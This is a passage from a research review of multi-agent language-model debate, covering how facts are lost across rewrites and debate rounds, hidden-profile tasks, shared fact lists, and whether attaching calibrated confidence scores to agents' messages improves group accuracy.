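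Early losses like these make sense when every agent uses the same model and the same instruction. The first agent drops whatever it has trouble expressing or treats as unimportant, and the next agent tends to keep what remains. In such a chain, going from no rewrites to one can matter more than going from one to six.

In other chains, the damage keeps growing. The weak model's free prose lost more than 20 points after the first hop, the rephrased news articles were still getting worse after 100 rewrites, and certainty in Belem and colleagues' X-ray findings kept rising through five paraphrases. To know how a particular chain behaves, a designer has to measure it at several hops.

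### When accuracy collapses within five stages

Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing over six hops, but Zeng also cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Both results can be true because the agents had to do different things in the two experiments.

Zeng attributes the contrast to the agents' instructions. The agents in the relay had to reproduce the whole brief, whereas stages in a planning system transform what they receive. A planner might turn a request into a list of steps and drop the reasons for them, and a later stage might need those reasons.

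The measures also differ. Zeng counts individual facts, while Ao and colleagues measure whether the final decision is right. One decision may need several facts at once, so a message can keep most of its facts and still be useless for many decisions. If a decision depends on six facts, and each has an 80% chance of arriving independently of the others, all six arrive only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time.

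Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, provide more direct evidence that transforming a message causes the damage. They split the solution of maths problems into three or four stages, each handled by a separate call to the same model. They compared a version in which each stage saw only the previous stage's output with one in which it also saw the original problem. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on 200 competition problems, where accuracy was 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it. A single call given the whole problem reached 79.5%.

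The size of the gap depended heavily on what the first stage had to write. In a three-stage version with Gemma-3-12B, hiding the problem from later stages lowered scores by the following number of percentage points.

| What the first stage had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities, the question and every relationship between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| The quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

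For the gem puzzle in Du and colleagues' debate, a bare list might read "175, 35, 2; find the total number of gems". The numbers are correct, but nobody could solve the puzzle without knowing which one to subtract and which to use for doubling. Asking for the relationships reduced the loss from using a list for all nine models that Bu and colleagues tested on the competition problems. Most of these models were small, but newer ones had the same weakness, and Gemma-4-12B lost 37.0 points in the four-stage version.

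Under the data-processing inequality, a later stage needs an outside source to recover lost information. The original problem can serve as that source, but only if the stage sees it after the loss. In one four-stage version, the second stage restated the problem as a bare list for the third. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose by 23.5 points when the third stage saw the original again, almost as much as the 25.0 points it gained when every stage saw it. When only the second stage saw the original, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, because that stage still wrote the same kind of list. All seven models showed this pattern on the competition problems.

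In a control on another set of maths problems, Bu and colleagues blanked out nearly all the words of the original problem but kept its layout. This recovered none of the loss, so the benefit of showing the original came from its content, not from the longer input. Where a single call had clearly beaten the divided version, showing every stage the original typically closed only 63% of the gap. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from dividing the work, since a stage that sees the whole problem may still follow a bad plan from the previous stage.

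## Do the facts survive if every message is passed word for word?

In a debate without a summariser, code delivers each message unchanged, but the agent that reads it then writes a new message and may leave out some of the facts.

Suppose one agent in the debate about the water main writes in round 1 that the survey covered only the northern half. In round 2, all the agents argue about costs, and none mentions the survey's coverage. If the system passes on only the latest round, the caveat is gone in round 3. A decisive sentence could also disappear in Wang and colleagues' fact-checking debates.

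This matters most when agents start with different facts, which the question itself does not supply.

### Following facts through three rounds

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through debates of this kind. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit, where readers had disagreed about whether the poster was in the wrong, and 1,044 news articles, each with a contentious yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each text into atomic facts, averaging 12 for a dilemma and 16 for an article. It marked about eight per text as critical, meaning that omitting them could change how someone understands or judges the issue. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets.

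Each agent received one set and a side to argue. All the agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. They each wrote a first post, then discussed the question for three rounds in one of three patterns. In the full pattern, every agent read all the others. In the chain, agents read only their neighbours, and in the tree, they read only the agents directly above and below them.

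According to the prompts in the appendix, each agent wrote its first post from a list of facts, with an instruction to mention all of them. After that, its input no longer included the list, only the question, its own previous post and the posts of the agents it was connected to, copied unchanged. Agents were asked to keep their known facts and the details of the event as much as possible. There was no word limit, but they were asked to write naturally, in "one coherent paragraph".

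After each round, GPT-5 identified the facts in every post, leaving out any that the post only partly stated. Wan and colleagues compared these facts with the original ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts in both sets by the number in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

For a whole group, X contains all the facts the agents started with, and Y contains every fact that appears in at least one current post. GPT-5 could only choose from the original facts, so the index is the share of those facts that still appear in at least one post.

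For a single agent, X is its own set of facts and Y is the set in its latest post. This score also falls when the post includes a fact learned from another agent. In one dilemma, a woman wonders whether to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip. One agent started with six facts about the case. Two rounds later, its post contained two of them and one it had learned from the other agents, so its score was 2/7, or 28.6%.

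The group scores are easier to interpret. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds.

| Model | Dilemmas: full, tree, chain | News: full, tree, chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5%, 35.3%, 36.0% | 32.2%, 27.6%, 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7%, 77.4%, 77.5% | 64.8%, 61.9%, 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3%, 77.2%, 78.1% | 71.5%, 70.2%, 70.9% |

The first posts contained nearly all the critical facts. The smallest loss was 21.7%, for Qwen on dilemmas in the full pattern. Wan and colleagues report the largest as 72.4%, for GPT-4.1 on news in the tree, but their results show a slightly higher loss in the chain, at 72.7%. The losses continued from round to round. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news in the full pattern, 65.9% of the critical facts remained after one round, 43.5% after two and 32.2% after three.

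The choice of model mattered more than the pattern, possibly in part because GPT-4.1 writes more briefly than the other models. When Wan and colleagues asked the models for brief descriptions of 100 other news articles, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

In a control, GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. They lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news articles, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion. Repeated rewriting alone loses some facts, as it does in relay chains, but most of the loss occurred only when the agents read one another's posts.

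The passport discussion suggests that this happens because an agent that has to respond to several others in one paragraph has less room for evidence. The agent's last post is longer than its first, but it never mentions the passport and mostly weighs what other agents had said about reminders and boundaries. The control cannot show whether having to respond is the main cause, because the agents who worked alone had nobody to answer but also had less to read.

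### Loss or reasonable concision?

Someone answering the same question for the third time would probably not repeat when the passport expired. That works between people who remember the conversation, but the agents in this experiment could not look back at earlier rounds. If every current post left out a fact, none of them could recover it.

The measure does not separate these two situations. It uses only the latest posts, so it would show the same loss in a debate where every agent could still read the full history. Wan and colleagues accept that some compression is necessary but do not establish how much is harmful.

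The choice of critical facts is also uncertain. When human annotators chose which of two facts was critical, they agreed with GPT-5 76.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

Specific details were somewhat more likely to disappear. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (broad summary), GPT-5 rated the surviving facts 2.73 on average and the lost ones 2.33.

GPT-5 also judged whether the surviving facts would give a reader a seriously wrong idea of the case. After one round, the facts that at least one agent still mentioned were misleading for 31.0% of the dilemmas and 33.9% of the news articles. After three rounds, these figures had risen to 64.5% and 58.4%. The facts that every agent mentioned were misleading in about 90% of cases or more, even after round 1. Very few facts appear in every post, and such a small selection would probably mislead however the debate had gone.

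Cases with fewer surviving facts were more likely to be misleading, but the correlation was moderate (−0.26 for dilemmas and −0.31 for news). Losing one important condition can distort a story more than losing several minor details.

Wan and colleagues came closest to measuring harm when they tested final decisions. They selected 100 dilemmas on which almost all human readers had agreed, and looked at those that a single model judged correctly from the full story. After a discussion, the majority of agents gave the wrong answer in 19.2% of these cases. The missing facts may not have caused all of these errors. In the main experiment, agents had to begin by defending an assigned side, and if the same was true here, some of them started out arguing for the wrong answer. The test also had no comparison group that discussed the cases with all the facts in view.

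Changing the agents' personalities did little to preserve facts. Stubborn agents kept more of their disagreement but not noticeably more of their evidence. Mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news articles, compared with 35.7% for groups that mixed three GPT models. Wan and colleagues conclude that variety slows the loss. However, groups of only Gemini or only Qwen agents kept more facts than the mixed groups, so the mixed groups' score may just be an average of how well each model keeps facts.

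### Facts that never come up

The agents in these debates had to state all their facts at the start, whereas in an ordinary discussion a fact may never come up.

Psychologists have studied this in human groups since Stasser and Titus published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* in 1985. In their task, now called a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a plausible but inferior option. Other facts, each known to only one member, reveal the better option when combined. According to *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), people are more likely to mention and repeat what several members already know, so discussion often reinforces the group's first preference. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which groups given a hidden profile were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members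 all had every fact.

Facts that several members know are more likely to come up by chance alone. If each of four members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability 0.3, and a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

The same calculation applies to later rounds of a debate in which agents see only the latest messages. Even after all four agents have read a fact, there is a 24% chance that none of them includes it in the next round and it is lost from the debate.

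Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the hidden profile for language models. In one task, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that East Town and West City are ready to receive people and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one other fact:

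- the river is just below the bridge to West City
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town
- a fire has blocked the truck

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the driveway to North Hill is the only option left. On this and two similar tasks, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 agents with 96 people in groups of four.

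| Who decided | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, agents that had the facts divided among them reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 34.8 points with three agents and by 0.6 points with seven, although these groups worked on different tasks.

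The prompt limited every message to one or two sentences, which might have left no room for some facts, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The leaders in the evacuation task each had only one private fact and many turns to mention it, and GPT-4.1 agents did worse with 20 rounds (13.3%) than with 15 (23.3%).

To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks.

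| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises it every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The system adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. A summary helped much less, at least with GPT-4.1, because it could include only what someone had already said. GPT-4.1 agents told to share all their information still reached only 46.7% on the three tasks used for the comparison with people.

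Newer models have the same difficulty. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran the 65 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and used a separate call to the model to make the decision. The decision was right 89.7% of the time when the model read all the facts, 35.9% when it read no notes, and 25.6% when it read the complete transcript of the discussion. The transcript led to worse decisions than no notes because the agents had mostly discussed the misleading facts they held in common. Their messages stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full, though this count relied on matching text and would miss paraphrases.

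*Silo-Bench* (2026), another test with divided information, similarly reports that performance collapses as tasks become more complex and groups grow.

### Keeping the facts outside the conversation

One remedy is a shared list of facts that code adds to every agent's input in every round. An agent can then write a short message without removing evidence from the debate. Wan and colleagues proposed such a list but tested neither it nor the simpler step of giving each agent its own facts again before every post.

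A list of facts adds little to the agents' input. In the earlier example with six agents and four rounds, a list of 16 facts with 20 tokens each adds 320 tokens to every input after the first round, or 5,760 in total. If the agents otherwise see only the latest round, the list increases their total input by about 11%.

The best evidence for a list comes from the last row of the table above, where the system itself added the facts to the messages. Han tested a separate table of facts on logic puzzles with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. For example, one card rules out answers K and E. Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B copied their cards into a fixed format. A program then checked each entry against the card, and a final agent answered from the table of valid entries.

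Accuracy depended on how many of the decisive clues reached the table. It was 26% when the table held an average of 35.7% of them, 96% when it held 76.0%, and 100% when it held them all. With the same cards and the same number of calls, the small model with the complete table scored 58 points higher than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B without one. These clues are one-line rules that code can check, so the result may not apply to evidence in ordinary arguments.

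In both experiments, the facts existed as separate items before the agents began. If facts first appear during a debate, a model has to extract them from the messages, which is another rewrite. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, measured how much such extraction can lower scores. A model turned long conversations into triples, the subject-relation-object format that Zeng also tested. Three agents then debated questions about the conversations for two rounds, and a judge gave the answer. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

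| What the agents read | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.503 | About 147,000 |
| Relevant passages, word for word | 0.304 | 6,405 |
| Relevant triples | 0.154 | 11,199 |

A wider search for triples found 76% of the necessary evidence, up from 30%, but F1 rose only to 0.155. The agents had the evidence but still could not use it well as triples. A list that quotes the original sentences therefore looks safer than one that converts them to triples, although the conversations in this experiment took place before the debate.

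A list also needs a rule for contradictions. Khan and colleagues planted false facts that contradicted true ones. F1 was 0.116 when the system passed on only the version it ranked highest, and 0.456 when it showed the agents the competing versions and their sources. Showing them also reduced the number of questions on which the false fact succeeded from 22 to 7 out of 122.

In *HEDGE*, Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) built a memory from the debate itself. A model splits each message into claims, and a small trained network decides whether to store each claim, hold it in reserve or drop it. The memory also records which claims support or refute one another. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy averaged 5.0 points higher than with the best competing multi-agent system, and debates took 34% fewer rounds. The gain may come as much from the recorded links or from dropping repetition as from preserving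 facts.

If the list becomes too long, some facts must be dropped. Imel and colleagues used 480 tasks, varying who held the helpful and the misleading facts, to compare rules for choosing which facts to keep. With Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the rarest facts first produced correct decisions in 64.0% of cases, no better than choosing at random (64.5%). Keeping the facts that concerned the stated criteria produced 72.6%, almost as high as keeping every fact (73.1%).

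But in one version of the classic hidden profile, where the misleading facts are shared and the helpful ones private, the relevance rule did 22 points worse than keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts are relevant too. No rule is always safe for a designer who doesn't know how the facts are distributed, which is a reason to keep the whole list if it fits.

A list can preserve only the facts that agents have stated, so the system may also have to ask agents for the others. Imel and colleagues told agents to give their evidence before making a recommendation. The accuracy of decisions based on the transcript rose by 30.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B but did not detectably change with Qwen2.5-7B.

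Babu and colleagues use a controller that chooses the next request and which agent should answer it. When it asks for a new fact, for example, it picks the agent that has spoken least. Their best controller averaged 83% accuracy on hidden-profile tasks across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, because the controller's accuracies are multiples of 1/45, while those for taking turns are multiples of 1/195, which would fit 65 tasks run three times each. The controller also tries out the possible requests before choosing one, so each turn takes several times as many model calls.

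## Does it help to attach a confidence score?

An agent's input can contain every fact and every message without indicating which message to trust. Annotating each message with a confidence score may help, because the score estimates how likely the message's answer is to be right.

### Where the score comes from

The agent can state its own confidence score when prompted to end its message with a line such as "Confidence: 70". This works with any model, even if its owner doesn't reveal how it chose its words.

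Another source is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. If the text has n tokens and the model gave the first a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, the average negative log-likelihood is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n.

The average negative log-probability of the tokens is zero when the model was certain of every token, and it grows as the tokens become less probable. Raising e to minus this average gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.51 and the score is e^(−0.51) = 0.6.

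Such a score measures how predictable the text is, so an unusual choice of words can lower it even when the answer is not in doubt. Scoring only the final answer avoids this, but an agent that has just derived 225 will probably write "225" with near certainty, whether or not the derivation is right.

The score can also come from repeated samples. If a model answers the gem puzzle ten times and gets 595 seven times, its score for 595 is 0.7. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) reports that these scores are generally better than those based on token probabilities but take more computation. They still fail when a model makes the same mistake every time.

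A useful score needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other. An agent that gives every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing between its messages. If an agent gives its right answers 0.98 and its wrong ones 0.96, it is badly calibrated, but its scores separate the two perfectly.

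### One confident agent against two doubtful ones

Code can print the confidence score beside the message, use it to weight the final vote, or adjust the reading model's attention to the message. It can also withhold messages with low scores.

The effect of a confidence score is clearest in voting, where it can change the result. Suppose agent A gives the correct answer to the gem puzzle, 595, with a score of 0.9, while B and C both answer 225 with scores of 0.4. An ordinary vote picks 225 by two to one, but a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, picks 595 by 0.9 to 0.8.

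Now suppose instead that A answers 225 with a score of 0.9, and B and C answer 595 with scores of 0.4. The ordinary vote would correctly pick 595, but the weighted vote picks 225. If A's answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 30% of the time, A should have had a weight of 0.3, and B and C would have won by 0.8 to 0.3. Printing the scores could also do harm before the vote, because B and C might see A's 0.9 and switch to 225.

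In many debates, all the agents are overconfident. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked each agent to include a confidence score from 0 to 100 in every message and showed the score to the other agents.

| Task and model | Average stated confidence after debate | Accuracy of individual agents | Confidence of right agents minus wrong agents, debate | The same gap after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
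| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 56.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 98.1% | 14.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 36.9% | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 98.9% | 59.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7% | 43.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Scores like these hardly affect a weighted vote. One agent can outvote two only if its score is higher than theirs combined, which is impossible when both of theirs are above 0.5. The scores are also of little use to a reader, who would have to notice the difference between 98 and 96. The gap in scores between right and wrong agents was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six comparisons. Because every debate showed the scores, the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the messages. Larger or newer models may judge their own answers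 better.

### Stretching the scores

In *ReConcile*, an early system by Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed a question for up to three rounds. Each agent read the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. Code then spread the confidence scores further apart and converted them into voting weights.

| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
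| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

With these weights, an agent at 0.95 outvotes two agents at 0.7 each by 0.8 to 0.6. It would lose to them with the raw scores. In the gem puzzle, A's 0.9 becomes 0.8 and the other two scores become 0.1 each, so A wins by 0.8 to 0.2. If A is wrong, the rescaling makes it much harder for the other two agents to outvote it.

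Confidence scores helped only slightly. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the weighted vote reached 79.0%, an ordinary majority vote 77.1%, and taking the most confident agent's answer 74.7%. When Chen and colleagues removed the scores from both the discussion and the vote, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the three different models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy more, to 72.2%. Rescaling the scores, rather than using them raw, added only about one correct answer per 100 questions on both StrategyQA and school maths.

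### Changing what the reader attends to

A confidence score printed in the input may have no effect on the model reading it, so Yoffe and colleagues also built the score into the way that model's network processes the messages.

To choose each new token, a language model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the choice. DebUnc multiplies the weight w of each token in an agent's message by m, which is 1 divided by that agent's uncertainty. It then scales all the changed weights by the same factor so that their total stays the same:

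new weight = w × m × (sum of w)/(sum of w × m).

Suppose a reader gives 30% of its attention to B's message, 30% to C's and the rest to the question. If B's uncertainty is 0.5 and C's is 1, their weights are multiplied by 2 and 1, which gives 60% and 30%. Scaling these back to the original total of 60% gives B 40% and C 20%.

Yoffe and colleagues ran three agents for three rounds, using small open models. Their main confidence score was the average entropy of the message, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. They also tested an ideal score, which used the answer key to mark each message right or wrong. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

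| Score and how the agents received it | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 53% | 63% |
| Real score, printed | 54% | 63% |
| Real score, through attention | 55% | 64% |
| Ideal score, printed | 57% | 67% |
| Ideal score, through attention | 67% | 72% |

These attention results come from the version that also rescales the reader's own earlier message. The margins of error are one or two points, so the real scores gave little or no clear gain. A second real score, which weights each token's negative log-likelihood by how much the token adds to the meaning, did no better with Mistral.

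Real confidence scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the entropy score ranked the right answer as more certain only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The agents also made poor use of the scores they were shown. Even when the scores were ideal, with a 10 on every right message and a 1 on every wrong one, including them raised accuracy by only four points with either model.

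The printed scores in DebUnc had another weakness, because the code scaled them so that the agents' average was about 5 out of 10. Three agents that were all nearly certain would therefore get the same scores as three that were all guessing.

Attention scaling requires a model whose code the designer can change, which rules out most commercial models. It is also imperfect, because a network reads its input in order. If C's message comes after B's, the network's representation of C's message contains some information from B's, so a higher weight for C also passes on part of what B wrote.

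### Putting different models on one scale

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) tested whether correcting the scores makes them more useful. In their system, ConfMAD, GPT-4o-mini debates either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The agents first answer independently, then take turns for two more rounds. Each message includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, which is either stated by the agent or derived from the token probabilities of its final answer.

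Before the debates, Lin and Hooi used separate practice questions to fit three kinds of correction:

- Platt scaling replaces a score s with 1/(1 + e^(−(As + B))), choosing A and B so that the results match how often the agent was right.
- Histogram binning sorts the practice answers into bands by score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its band. If A's answers near 0.9 were right 30% of the time, its 0.9 becomes 0.3.
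- Temperature scaling divides the values from which the model calculates its token probabilities by a constant. It works only for scores based on those probabilities.

The next table compares debates without scores, with uncorrected scores and with scores corrected by Platt scaling. BIGGSM contains long calculations, and BBH is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Partner of GPT-4o-mini and task | No scores | Token scores, raw → corrected | Stated scores, raw → corrected |
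|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.1% | 62.7% → 63.2% | 60.8% → 65.5% |
| Llama, BBH | 73.0% | 74.8% → 76.3% | 76.3% → 76.7% |
| Llama, MMLU | 78.3% | 80.4% → 83.3% | 82.9% → 83.1% |
| Llama, MATH | 69.3% | 71.9% → 71.1% | 73.0% → 72.5% |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 69.3% | 69.4% → 74.7% | 70.8% → 73.0% |
| Phi, BBH | 73.8% | 77.8% → 77.7% | 76.0% → 78.1% |
| Phi, MMLU | 80.5% | 80.1% → 83.5% | 82.9% → 83.4% |
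| Phi, MATH | 75.5% | 78.4% → 78.5% | 78.4% → 78.4% |

Debates with corrected scores did better than debates without scores in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 3.5 points. Correcting the scores added about 1.4 points on average and sometimes nothing. Histogram binning was unreliable, and in some cases it lowered the confidence scores of correct agents too much.

Platt scaling normally keeps one agent's answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot make that agent's scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it can make the scores of two different models comparable, so it probably helps less in a debate between copies of one model.

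Part of the improvement comes from how the system chose the final answer when the two agents still disagreed. The version with scores took the more confident agent's answer, while the version without scores picked one at random. But the individual agents also ended up more accurate with corrected scores, in every pairing and on every task. On MMLU, for example, Llama's final accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.4% with corrected token scores.

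The instructions may have contributed to that gain. The agents in ConfMAD were told to pay special attention to the scores and to examine an answer further if its score was low. The version without scores presumably lacked this advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of asking agents to check doubtful answers.

Debate with scores also did not always beat working alone. Phi reached 76.0% on BIGGSM by itself, more than in any of its debates with GPT-4o-mini. Llama alone reached 82.0% on MMLU. Debate without scores lowered this to 78.3%, but with corrected scores it was slightly above 82.0%. The scores may have helped mainly by stopping the weaker agent from misleading the stronger one.

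### Two less favourable tests

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* varied six features of a debate one at a time, including whether the agents could see one another's confidence scores. The agents solved logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who can do either. Each agent assigned a role to every player and stated its confidence in each assignment.

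A statistical analysis of 745 results controlled for team size, puzzle size, the agents' initial accuracy and several other factors. Showing the scores was associated with a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the share of correct roles, but the standard error was 1.7 points, so the rise could be due to chance. A concern raised in the study was that visible scores might cause cascades of overconfidence, but the analysis found no significant effect on agreement either.

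This result doesn't contradict ConfMAD. With that standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of almost 6, a range that includes ConfMAD's average gain of 3.5. The agents in the puzzles also stated their own confidence scores, which were used without correction.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a general benefit from confidence scores. The paper tests adapted versions of ConfMAD and DebUnc with 30 pairs of open models on five tasks. The agents exchanged reasoning only once. The table shows the change in F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses, relative to the better agent working alone.

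| Task | Ordinary debate | ConfMAD, token scores | ConfMAD, stated scores | DebUnc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | −4.82 | −5.05 | −5.31 | −20.29 |
| Author's stance (VAST) | −6.02 | −6.07 | −6.16 | −11.71 |
| Author's stance (EZStance) | −8.20 | −7.92 | −7.25 | −10.88 |
| Hate speech (HatEval) | −3.25 | −3.41 | −2.77 | −3.97 |
| College subjects (MMLU) | +4.37 | +4.10 | +4.41 | +2.43 |

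ConfMAD stayed within one point of ordinary debate throughout. The baseline may explain much of the contrast with Lin and Hooi's results. Here, the ordinary debate used the answer of whichever agent had done better on practice questions, and a confidence score can improve on that much less than on a random choice. The models were also smaller, and judging an author's stance leaves more room for interpretation than solving a maths problem. DebUnc's large losses may come partly from adapting the method, since the original used three agents.

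### When a score informs and when it hurries the group

In the mathematical model that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, agents treat each answer they read as one more vote for that answer. If all votes count equally, an agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average, however long the debate continues. The belief rises on average if votes count in proportion to their confidence scores and answers with higher scores are more likely to be right.

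Suppose 60% of the answers in a large group are right. If all answers are weighted equally, right answers make up 60% of the evidence each agent counts. If answers are weighted by confidence score, and right answers average 0.9 while wrong ones average 0.6, the share of right answers rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24) = 69%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 50%.

Models can learn to produce and use better scores. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models in debates, rewarding them for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. They rewarded a control version only for right answers. Both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers. Training with scores did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. This suggests that calibrated scores help a little.

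The value of a score also depends on when the agent gives it. Lin and Hooi looked at disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and Phi on MMLU in which one agent was right. With Platt scaling, the right agent had the higher token score in 66.8% of cases before the agents read each other's messages, and in 57.5% after one round of debate. With raw scores, the figure fell from 60.8% to 27.3%, so after the round, choosing the less confident agent would have worked better than choosing the more confident one. The disagreements that remain after a round are probably harder, which may explain part of the fall.

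High scores make agents agree sooner whether or not the answer is right. If the most confident agent is wrong and the others follow it, all three agents give the same answer in the next round, perhaps all with high scores. Their answers then look like independent confirmations, even though they all come from one agent's mistake.

Agreement after a debate is weak evidence that an answer is correct, even when no confidence scores are attached. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with having agents reconsider alone. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round, and that a verification step corrected errors when used before the debate but none when used afterwards. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), code ended each debate as soon as all the agents agreed.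 On engineering questions, 17.4% of the answers accepted this way were wrong.

A system that combines scores should therefore count agreement as less than independent support. If two agents with scores of 0.8 agree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the combined probability is

0.8 × 0.8/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%.

Elahi and colleagues used practice questions to fit a discount that corrects for evidence the agents shared. In log-odds, the combined support was typically only 65% of what it would be if the agents were independent, which lowers the 94% to 86%. Averaged over the model pairs, the discount roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 10.0 to 5.5 points with token scores. It did not change which answers the system chose.

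On this evidence, a confidence score is most likely to be informative when the agent gives it before reading other messages, when it has separated right answers from wrong ones on practice questions, and when different models' scores are on the same scale. Raw scores that are all near 100 add almost no information, and an agent that is confident but wrong can persuade agents that had the right answer to change it.

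### Which step is doubtful?

A score for a whole message shows how much doubt there is, but not which steps it comes from. In the earlier example, two steps with probabilities of 95% and 60% gave a conclusion with 57%. Two steps with probabilities of about 75.5% each give the same result. A reader who sees only 57% cannot tell whether to check one step or both.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a doubtful step almost entirely. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99, their geometric mean is 0.99. If one of those tokens is instead a guessed figure with a probability of 0.2, the mean falls only to 0.974. The individual probabilities would show where the guess is, but a token can also have a low probability just because the model had several good ways to phrase the same thing. ConfMAD's token score covers only the final answer, not the steps leading to it.

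The writer could score each step separately. In the message about the water main, the 18% loss might get a 95 and the claim that such losses double within five years a 40, which would direct the other agents to the weak point. A "possibly" in the text also marks a weak point, but less precisely, and only if no rewrite removes it. Lin and Hooi list scores for individual steps as an idea they have not tried. The closest test was the logic puzzles, where the agents scored each player's role separately and showing those scores had no clear effect. But an argument doesn't divide as naturally into steps as a puzzle does into players, so someone has to decide where each step ends.

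## Does it help to say who wrote a message or whether it was checked?

The software that runs a debate can add its own labels to a message. It has a record of which agent wrote the message, and it can compare a quotation with its source or run a separate model to check the answer.

### "Your opinion" and "other agents' opinions"

Most debate prompts already contain an author label. The template from Du and colleagues presents one answer as the reader's own and the rest as solutions from other agents. The label might lead a reader to keep its own answer, or adopt another agent's, just because of who wrote it.

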